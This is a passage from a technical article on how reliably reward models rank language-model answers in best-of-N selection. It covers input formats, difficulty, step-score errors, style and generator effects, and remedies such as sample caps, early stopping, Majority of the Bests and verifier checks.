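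### What the reward model is given to read

Even with the same reward model and the same answers, the input format can change the result. Gui and colleagues scored 256 answers to each of 500 MATH problems in four formats:

- **Normal:** the question is the user's message and the solution is the assistant's reply.
- **Answer only:** the solution is the user's message, and there is nothing else.
- **Masked:** the normal format, with "[Question omitted]" in place of the question.
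- **Shuffled:** the normal format, with the question from a different problem.

The loss in the table is the drop in best-of-N accuracy from the best N to N = 256.

| Reward model | Format | Rank accuracy | Tail excess, top 1% (points) | Best N | Loss (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu-3 8B | Normal | 74.1% | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Answer only | 58.1% | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Tulu-3 8B | Masked | 69.8% | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 |
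| Tulu-3 8B | Shuffled | 61.3% | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Normal | 81.2% | +8.4 | 256 | 0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Answer only | 79.9% | +10.1 | 256 | 0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Masked | 79.2% | +8.9 | 256 | 0 |
| Skywork Qwen3-4B | Shuffled | 63.9% | +0.5 | 8 | 2.3 |

Only the 6.0-point loss is larger than chance can explain (95% interval 3.2 to 8.8). The missing question can't be the whole cause, because Tulu-3 still ranked 69.8% of pairs correctly when masking hid the question. The answer-only format also removes the assistant's reply, which is the part a reward model normally scores. A tester who made this formatting mistake could easily conclude that Tulu-3 is unreliable on math.

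The top answers also changed with the format. In the normal format, Tulu-3's top 1% of answers were 8.4 points more likely than the rest to contain a boxed final answer, but in the answer-only format they were 2.6 points less likely. The verifier checks the boxed answer, so a solution without one usually counts as wrong.

Low rank accuracy alone doesn't produce such a decline. On GSM8K, Tulu-3's rank accuracy in the answer-only format was even lower, at 56.9%, but best-of-N accuracy fell only 0.2 points after its peak, well within the noise.

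With code, a tester can also give the reward model the program's output. *BigCodeArena* (2025) tested this on about 4,700 human votes between programs, and most models agreed with the votes more often when they had the output. A few agreed less often, including InternVL3-78B, which fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The votes record people's preferences, so they are only indirect evidence about correctness.

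### Problem difficulty

*Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) compared stored reward-model scores on all problems with those on hard problems, where the generator, Llama-3.1-8B, had a pass rate below 20%. The table shows pooled AUCs for six of the reward models.

| Reward model | MATH: all | MATH: hard | GPQA: all | GPQA: hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwenPRM (lowest step score) | 0.88 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.44 |
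| EurusPRM-Stage2 (lowest step score) | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| GRM | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| InternLM2-7B-Reward | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.51 |
| Skywork | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.52 |
| ArmoRM | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.57 | 0.52 |

Most of the AUCs are lower on hard problems, but this doesn't show that ranking within a problem gets worse. The AUCs are pooled across problems, so leaving out the easy ones can lower them even if the order of the answers to each problem stays the same.

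Pooling may also understate how well the last four models in the table, which were trained on preferences, rank answers to the same problem. In PPE, InternLM2-7B-Reward correctly ordered 73% of answer pairs from the same MATH problem, although PPE used different generators.

The 0.44 on hard GPQA problems may partly reflect lucky guesses. The questions have four options, so blind guessing is right 25% of the time. A process reward model may rightly give low scores to correct answers reached by bad reasoning.

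In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) describe a judge that ranked answers well but was less well calibrated. They built it from a 27B language model to output the probability that an answer is correct, and used that probability as the reward for training Qwen3-1.7B. When they trained only on hard problems, the judge's pooled AUC was still 0.89, but its average probability was 0.28, although only 17% of the answers were correct.

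At a threshold of 0.5, the judge accepted 65% of the correct answers and 9–10% of the wrong ones. About 58% of the accepted answers were therefore correct, more than three times the share among all answers. A system with this fixed threshold would lose about a third of the correct answers. ADAP wouldn't have this problem, since it uses only the order of the scores.

In a run on a wider range of problems, Agnihotri and Kapoor also compared answers to the same problem. When only one of eight answers was correct, the judge ranked it first 59.3% of the time, compared with 12.5% for random scores. So a problem can be hard for the generator without being hard for the reward model, especially when the reward model is much larger. On HMMT, the problems may have been hard for both, because Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B is about the same size as the model that wrote the solutions. Dughmi and colleagues' results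 can't confirm this, but rescoring the same solutions with a much stronger reward model could.

### Errors in step scores

ADAP's math scores came from a process reward model, which can accept a wrong step (a false positive) or reject a correct one (a false negative). *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) argues that false positives harm best-of-N more than false negatives do.

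Their theorem assumes that the reward model accepts or rejects whole solutions and that best-of-N returns a random accepted solution. As N grows, accuracy approaches the share of accepted solutions that are correct, the same ceiling as in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*.

With a 20% pass rate, if the filter accepts every correct solution and 10% of the wrong ones, accuracy can't exceed 71%, however many solutions the generator writes. If the filter rejects half the correct solutions but never accepts a wrong one, accuracy still approaches 100%, though the search takes about twice as many samples.

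False negatives lower the limit when there are also false positives. In the example, a filter that accepts 10% of wrong solutions has a limit of 71%, which falls to 56% if the filter also rejects half the correct ones. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that false negatives only slow the search, which is true when there are no false positives, the case their theorem covers.

On PRMBench, a benchmark of labelled reasoning steps, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of the correct steps but also 69% of the wrong ones. The researchers partly blame training data in which most steps are correct. In the human-labelled data from *Let's Verify Step by Step*, 73% of steps are correct but only 14% of complete solutions are. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B was trained on different, automatically labelled data, so the imbalance in the human-labelled data explains its errors only indirectly.

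A rough calculation shows how a reward model's errors on single steps affect its accuracy on whole solutions. Suppose each solution has ten steps, wrong solutions have exactly one wrong step, and a solution passes only if the reward model accepts every step. If the model's errors on different steps are independent, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B would pass 62% of correct solutions and 45% of wrong ones. If half of all solutions are correct, 58% of those that pass would be correct.

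Agrawal and colleagues' retrained version, PRISM, accepts 87% of correct steps and 47% of wrong ones. In the same calculation, it passes only 26% of correct solutions and 14% of wrong ones, and 65% of the solutions it passes are correct. PRISM is more accurate than the original, but it rejects many more correct solutions, so a search would need more samples to find one that passes.

The calculation doesn't apply directly to ADAP, which ranks solutions by the score of the last step alone, so an early mistake affects the ranking only if it lowers that score. This choice could partly explain ADAP's weak math ranking. Ranking the same solutions by their lowest step score, or by the product of their step scores, would test this with little extra work.

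### Wrong answers that look good

Agnihotri and Kapoor suggest that code is difficult to score partly because a model that reads a program without running it can miss an unusual input that makes the program fail a hidden test. Their judge was less reliable on code than on math even when it was confident. The table uses 1,024 answers from each PPE benchmark.

| Benchmark | Correct overall | Answers scored above 0.9 | Correct among those |
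|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 36% | 128 | 87% |
| MMLU-Pro | 48% | 224 | 94% |
| IFEval | 50% | 197 | 91% |
| GPQA | 39% | 49 | 76% |
| MBPP+ | 60% | 487 | 74% |

The judge scored 487 programs above 0.9, and a quarter of these were wrong. This is clear evidence of overconfidence but weaker evidence of bad ranking. Those programs are the top 48% of the coding answers, while the 128 math answers are the top 12.5%, so the highest-scored programs could still be much more reliable. The problem also depends on the reward model. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a preference model, separated correct from incorrect programs better than the judge did, although it was worse on MATH.

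Gui and colleagues examined the wrong programs that the six failing reward models ranked in the top four. Compared with other wrong programs, these were typically 13% longer and had about three more lines. They were slightly more likely to be valid Python and to include a description of the function. They were also 12.8 points more likely to come with text outside the code, and 13.3 points less likely to contain repeated examples or assertions. These programs look more polished, which is consistent with presentation raising their scores. But this is only a correlation, since nobody edited the programs to see whether their scores changed.

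RM-Bench tests the effect of style more directly. Its "hard" comparisons pair a better answer in a plainer style with a worse answer in a more elaborate one, according to *BiasReducer* (2026). A reward model that assigned scores at random would score the better answer higher 50% of the time.

| Reward model | Hard | Normal | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SkyworkRM-1.7B | 54.5% | 82.3% | 92.8% |
| CodeScaler-1.7B | 61.5% | 83.2% | 91.7% |
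| AceCodeRM-7B | 62.2% | 74.4% | 79.9% |

SkyworkRM's accuracy was barely above chance when style favoured the worse answer. Zhu and colleagues' training on code raised this accuracy by 7 points, much more than it changed the other accuracy figures. The resulting model, CodeScaler, may therefore be less affected by style than its small gain on coding pairs suggests. However, these accuracy figures also include chat and safety questions, so they don't measure correctness alone.

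Answer length has no consistent effect on reward-model scores. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested this on grade-school math by lengthening correct answers from an average of 171 words to 477 while keeping them correct. An older reward model based on DeBERTa gave the longer versions higher scores, while some newer ones gave them lower scores, apparently because their developers had overcorrected for the earlier bias toward longer answers.

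In the samples Bae used, correct answers were shorter than incorrect ones. Correct MATH solutions from Pythia-1.4B averaged 349 characters, compared with 609 for incorrect ones. For CodeContests programs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the averages were 299 and 443. A reward model that favours long answers would do badly on such samples. But harder problems also had longer answers, so differences between problems explain part of the gap.

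### The generator

The same reward model can succeed with one generator and fail with another, even on the same benchmark. Eurus-RM-7B's tail excess on MBPP+ averaged close to zero (−1.4 points) across four generators, but Gui and colleagues report very different results for two of them.

| Generator | Tail excess (points) | Loss from best N to N = 32 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | +13.0 | 1.1 |
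| Claude 3 Haiku | −12.7 | 17.8 |

Eurus-RM-7B was therefore useful for choosing among Llama's programs but harmful for choosing among Claude's. The other five failing reward models also had a positive tail excess with some generators and a negative one with others. A reward model can have a positive average across generators and still fail seriously with one of them.

In PPE, each generator answered a different set of tasks, so some of the difference between generators may come from the tasks. Chance is unlikely to explain the result for Eurus-RM-7B. If the tasks were split evenly, each generator had about 127 tasks, and random scores would rarely produce a tail excess of more than a few points.

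One possible reason is that generators make different kinds of mistakes. A weak model may write obviously broken programs, while a stronger one may write clean programs that fail on a single unusual input. This could also help explain ADAP's good coding results, since its programs came from a 3B base model. If so, CodeScaler's AUC would be lower with a stronger generator on the same problems, but Dughmi and colleagues tried other generators only in math.

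Agrawal and colleagues expect reward models to make more mistakes on answers from unfamiliar generators. They tested this on 100 MATH problems with two generators, one from the reward model's own family, Qwen, and one from the Llama family. Replacing the original reward model with PRISM helped the Llama generator more, which suggests that the original's errors had affected its results more. They chose final answers by adding up the scores of all solutions that agreed, so this isn't a direct test of choosing the highest-scored solution. Unfamiliarity is an unlikely cause of ADAP's weak math ranking, because the generator and the reward model both came from the Qwen2.5-Math series.

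Some reward models transfer well to new generators. Agnihotri and Kapoor calibrated their judge on math answers from PPE's four generators, then used it on 25,600 answers from Qwen3-1.7B. Its pooled AUC was 0.956, and its average probability stayed 4 to 6 points below the true accuracy throughout training, even as the generator changed.

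## What to do when the test fails

A developer whose reward model fails the test may try to recalibrate it by fitting a curve that turns each score into the probability that the answer is correct. The usual choice is a logistic curve with a positive slope. Because this curve is strictly increasing, it doesn't change the order of each prompt's answers, so the results of best-of-N and ADAP stay the same.

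Isotonic regression can do slightly more because it can create ties. In the earlier three-score example, it merges the middle and high scores. Picking at random among the tied answers then raises the accuracy of best-of-N with very many samples from 33% to 75%. A curve that goes down as well as up could reorder the answers. For the imaginary reward model that does badly at the highest scores, it would put the fourth band first and raise the accuracy with very many samples from 40% to 70%. Both repairs need labels, and they work on new prompts only if the success rate falls at the same scores on those prompts.

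Recalibration is more useful for systems that accept every answer above a fixed score. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* uses 19 reward models to score wrong answers that a 70B and an 8B Llama model gave to MATH problems. At a fixed threshold, 16 of the 19 accepted the 70B model's wrong answers more often than the 8B model's. When the threshold was set separately for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed, only nine did, which is about the number expected by chance.

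### Capping the number of samples

The simplest remedy that works is to sample fewer answers. In the split-half trials described earlier, Gui and colleagues applied a cap only if the tail excess was negative on the first half of the prompts, and otherwise kept 32 answers. They chose the cap from eight budgets between 1 and 32. They measured the gain on the other half, which matters because the best of eight noisy results tends to look too good on the data used to select it. On MBPP+, this procedure used 32 labelled programs for each of 507 tasks.

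The cap raised accuracy over best-of-32 by an average of 0.85 percentage points across all 65 pairs of reward model and benchmark, and by an average of 9.2 points across the six pairs with negative tail excess. Across the other 59 pairs, the average change was almost zero. Gains on the six pairs ranged from 3.9 to 17.1 points, and four of them remained significant after correction for multiple tests.

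For the four reward models that do best with a single answer, capping the number of answers only undoes the harm. Eurus-RM-7B does best with two answers, but with a rank accuracy of 53.7%, its pick would be only about 2 points more accurate than a random one, even at a pass rate of 50%.

### Soft selection by rank

A developer can also keep all 32 answers and pick one at random, favoring those with higher scores. In this method, called soft selection by rank, the chance of returning an answer at quantile u of the reward scores is proportional to e^(λu). At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches best-of-N. At λ = 4, about a third of the choices from a large pool fall in the top 10%. Gui and colleagues chose λ on one half of the prompts and measured the gain on the other.

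| Method | Gain over best-of-32, all 65 pairs (points, 95% interval) | Gain on the six failing pairs (points, 95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Budget cap | 0.85 (0.19 to 1.68) | 9.2 (5.2 to 13.8) |
| Soft selection by rank | 0.68 (−0.03 to 1.56) | 9.2 (5.1 to 13.4) |

The results are similar because both methods move weight away from the top of the ranking. Soft selection lost about 0.2 points on average over the 59 pairs that didn't need a remedy. It also requires the developer to generate and score all 32 answers, while a cap of two requires only two. On the imaginary reward model that is bad at the top, soft selection reaches at most 47.5%, compared with just under 50% for best-of-3. Because soft selection has no clear advantage in accuracy, the cap is usually the better choice.

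### Stopping early without labels

A cap applies to a whole benchmark, but the best budget can differ from one prompt to the next. Yano and colleagues propose a rule that sets a separate limit for each prompt and needs no correctness labels:

1. Generate and score at least 32 answers.
2. Fit a mixture of two normal distributions to the scores. Treat the one with the higher mean as the correct answers and the other as the incorrect ones.
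3. If the lower distribution is wider, estimate the number of samples at which the highest incorrect score catches up with the highest correct one.
4. Stop if the search has already reached that number, and return the highest-scored answer so far. Otherwise, generate more answers and repeat.

The rule can mislabel the two groups when incorrect answers have the higher mean score. If the incorrect answers also have the wider spread, the rule never stops, because the correct answers form the lower and narrower distribution. The developer then gets ordinary best-of-N, whose accuracy keeps falling as N grows. If the correct answers have the wider spread, the rule can stop even though more samples would eventually help.

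This harmful combination occurred on only 1.4% of problem instances in the pools of 10,000 answers. Stopping only when the means differ by at least 1 would reduce this to 0.4%, but it would also reduce the share of instances where stopping could help from 70.8% to 57.2%. A gap of 1 is also large for some reward models and small for others. On MATH answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average gap was about 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 and about 7 for Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B.

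The next table shows the effect of early stopping at a planned budget of 8,192 answers, over all problems and in the hacking cases described earlier.

| Reward model | All problems, no stopping | All problems, early stopping | Hacking cases, no stopping | Hacking cases, early stopping | Samples saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | 37.3% | 37.3% | 3.7% | 7.9% | 27.6% |
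| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-4B | 37.5% | 37.6% | 17.9% | 20.0% | 21.0% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B | 39.5% | 39.4% | 4.9% | 8.6% | 27.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 34.3% | 35.0% | 5.7% | 11.6% | 32.0% |

The main benefit is using 21% to 32% fewer samples with almost the same overall accuracy. In the hacking cases, the rule recovers only part of the lost accuracy. With Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-1.7B, for example, accuracy on these problems was 15.8% at 32 answers, twice what early stopping achieves.

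The method also doesn't work for the worst reward models, because it requires at least 32 answers. The six reward models that fail on MBPP+ do best with one or two, so the method would always stop too late. Yano and colleagues set the minimum at 32 because their approximation for the highest score is off by 3–4% with that many answers. A mixture of two distributions may also separate answers by something other than correctness. If every answer to a prompt is wrong, the fit still produces a "correct" group.

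### Majority of the Bests

Best-of-N can return a wrong answer even when the right one is its most likely result. *Majority of the Bests* measures this on 500 math problems from MMLU-Pro. On about 175 of them, best-of-64 had between a 10% and a 90% chance of success, so the result depended heavily on which 64 answers the generator happened to write. If repeated runs would return the correct answer 45% of the time and three different wrong answers 25%, 20% and 10% of the time, a single run fails 55% of the time, but a vote among many runs picks the correct answer.

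Repeated runs are expensive, so the method imitates them by resampling one pool:

1. Generate and score N answers.
2. Draw m of them at random, with replacement, and record the final answer of the one with the highest score.
3. Repeat this about 10,000 times.
4. Return the final answer that won most often.

The method needs no labels, and the resampling takes very little compute. The subsample size m must be much smaller than N. With m = N, the pool's highest-scored answer would appear in about 63% of the resamples and win all of them, so the result would be the same as best-of-N. The square root of N is a simple choice. With N = 128 and m = 11, the highest-scored answer wins only about 8% of the resamples, which limits the effect of one badly overrated solution. An adaptive rule, which picks the m at which a small change in m alters the distribution of winners least, performed about as well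 as the square root.

Majority of the Bests outperformed best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, generator and reward model. The table gives its accuracy on 500 MATH problems with N = 128 and the adaptive m. Majority voting returns the most common final answer without using the scores.

| Reward model | Generator | Best-of-N | Majority voting | Majority of the Bests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
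| ArmoRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 51.6% | 60.7% | 62.9% |
| ArmoRM | Gemma-2-9B | 52.2% | 52.9% | 56.2% |
| ArmoRM | Qwen2.5-3B | 60.6% | 66.4% | 68.5% |
| GRM | Llama-3.1-8B | 56.7% | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| GRM | Gemma-2-9B | 55.0% | 52.9% | 57.5% |
| GRM | Qwen2.5-3B | 64.0% | 66.4% | 70.0% |

The gain over best-of-N is up to 11.4 points, but plain majority voting achieves much of it without a reward model. The gain over majority voting is 2.1 to 4.6 points, which is a fairer estimate of what the scores add.

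Voting helps only if the correct answer is the most common winner. If a wrong answer wins more often, voting turns a moderate chance of success into almost certain failure. Using m answers instead of N also hurts when the generator rarely produces the correct answer but the reward model reliably scores it highest.

The method also works only when final answers can match exactly. Two correct programs rarely have the same text, so it can't be applied directly to code, where all six PPE failures occurred. A developer could group programs by their outputs on a set of inputs, but the published experiments cover only math, science and commonsense questions.

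### Pessimistic and tail-adaptive selection

Soft selection by rank ignores how far apart the scores are, but other methods use the scores' values to decide how strongly to favour the top answers. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) proposes a pessimistic rule, which discounts high scores because they may be errors. The rule penalises selection that departs too far from what the generator would normally produce. An answer's chance of selection then grows roughly in proportion to its score, instead of exponentially as in ordinary soft selection. An answer with a score of 1 is about twice as likely to be selected as one with a score of 0.5. An exponential rule with weights e^(10r), where r is the score, would make it about 148 times as likely.

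Huang and colleagues prove that, beyond a point set by the strength of the penalty, more samples do not make their pessimistic rule worse. Best-of-N has no such guarantee. In their experiments on GSM8K with the OASST reward model, best-of-N accuracy rose and then fell, while the pessimistic rule's accuracy did not fall.

The quality of the result depends on two quantities. One is the mean squared error ε² between the score and the true reward, averaged over the generator's answers. The other is coverage, written C, which measures how rarely the generator produces the answers that an ideal policy would return. If the ideal policy returns only correct answers, in the generator's own proportions, C is 1/p for a pass rate of p. Huang and colleagues prove that for any selection method and any C of at least 16 that the generator allows, there is a case where its expected reward is at least

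¼·√(C·ε²)

below that of the ideal policy. With C = 16, which corresponds to a pass rate of about 6%, and a mean squared error of 0.04, the shortfall is 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. No selection rule can fully make up for a poor reward model.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) uses the exponential rule, the proportional rule or a setting in between, depending on the prompt. It rescales the scores to between 0 and 1 and estimates how many are close to 1. The method assumes that the share of answers within u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ), where κ differs between prompts. At κ = 0.5, only 1% of the answers score above 0.9, so the method strongly favours the highest-scoring answers. At κ = 4, 56% score above 0.9, and the method favours the highest-scoring answers less strongly. The average score is already 0.8 in that case, so selection can raise it by at most 0.2 but still risks picking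 an overrated answer.

Hsu and colleagues report improvements over fixed rules on math, multiple-choice and preference tasks. Estimating κ requires no labels, but like the spread of the top scores, it can't show whether the highest-scored answers are correct.

Both methods depend on the scale of the scores, so recalibration can change their results, though not those of best-of-N. The pessimistic rule also requires the generator's probability of writing each answer. PPE has neither rescaled scores nor these probabilities, so Gui and colleagues could not compare the two methods with their own budget cap. Because both methods still favour higher scores, neither can compensate for a reward model that ranks wrong answers above correct ones.

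### Checking answers with a verifier

If a verifier, such as a set of unit tests or a proof checker, is available when the system answers, the developer can use it instead of the reward model to choose the final answer. Matching against a published answer works only for problems whose answers the developer already has.

The scores could still decide which answers to check, as they do in ADAP. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much better the top answers are. Suppose a search checks only the top share q of the generator's answers, and checking one answer costs c times as much as generating and scoring one. From the cost formulas given earlier, this is cheaper than checking every answer only if the top answers are correct more than

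(1/q + c) / (1 + c)

times as often as the average answer.

| Cost of a check (c) | Required ratio, top half | Required ratio, top eighth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 4.50 |
| 10 | 1.09 | 1.64 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 1.07 |

The required ratio is always above 1, so if the tail excess is zero or negative, the developer should check answers regardless of score and can skip scoring them. The same applies when scores are modestly useful and checks take few resources. If the benchmark's prompts vary widely in difficulty, the developer should compare total resources used instead of average ratios, because hard prompts account for most of the checks.

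Stopping at the first accepted answer also helps. On CodeContests, *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* finds that stopping early matched a fixed plan's success rate almost exactly while using 5–25% less of the budget. Using the leftover budget on unsolved problems raised the success rate by 0.56 points on average.

A weaker verifier, such as a language model acting as judge, can lower the success rate. On SWE-bench Verified, where agents fix real software bugs, a single attempt succeeded 32.5% of the time. Submitting it only if a judge gave it a probability of being correct above 0.5 lowered this to 25.1%, because the judge rejected some correct fixes and there was no second attempt to submit. Repeating the check helps only if the judges' errors differ. Using nine judge calls per answer instead of one raised success on GPQA by up to 4.8 points, but had almost no effect on MATH, where a third of the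 wrong answers were accepted by at least six of eight judges.

Whether a judge or a score selects answers better also varies by benchmark. On MATH, picking the answer with the highest combined score from many weak verifiers succeeded 86–93% of the time, compared with about 81% when judges picked the answer. On GPQA, the combined score succeeded about 43% of the time, compared with 46–49% for a single judge call per answer. The planner in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* makes such choices using a labelled pilot, typically 32 answers per problem on half of the problems. Its best version for each setting came within 0.65 points of the best choice in hindsight, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting.

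### A worked decision for MBPP+

Suppose a developer uses Eurus-RM-7B to choose among 32 programs for each MBPP+ task, and the test gives the slightly negative tail excess reported earlier. The developer can then proceed as follows:

1. Separate the results by generator. The tail excess is +13.0 points for programs from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and −12.7 for those from Claude 3 Haiku, so a single cap would suit neither.
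2. Rule out the methods that can't help. Increasing recalibration leaves the order unchanged, Majority of the Bests needs matching final answers, and label-free stopping can't stop before 32 programs.
3. If no tests are available at answering time, keep best-of-32 for Llama's programs, since it is within 1.1 points of the best budget. For Claude's programs, choose a cap on half of the tasks and confirm it on the other half. The possible gain is up to 17.8 points. With only about 127 tasks per generator, the developer should label more tasks before relying on the exact cap.
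4. If tests are available, run them on Claude's programs in the order they arrive and return the first that passes. On a task with a 60% pass rate, this takes 1.7 tests on average.
5. For Llama's programs, compare the tail excess with the cost of a test. If a test costs ten times as much as a program, checking only the top eighth requires those programs to be correct 1.64 times as often as average. A tail excess of 13 points achieves this only if the pass rate is about 20% or lower. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's sample from all four PPE generators, 60% of the MBPP+ programs were correct, so the developer should probably test Llama's programs in order of arrival too. If a test costs 100 times as much as a program, the required ratio is only 1.07, and checking the highest-scored programs first is worthwhile.
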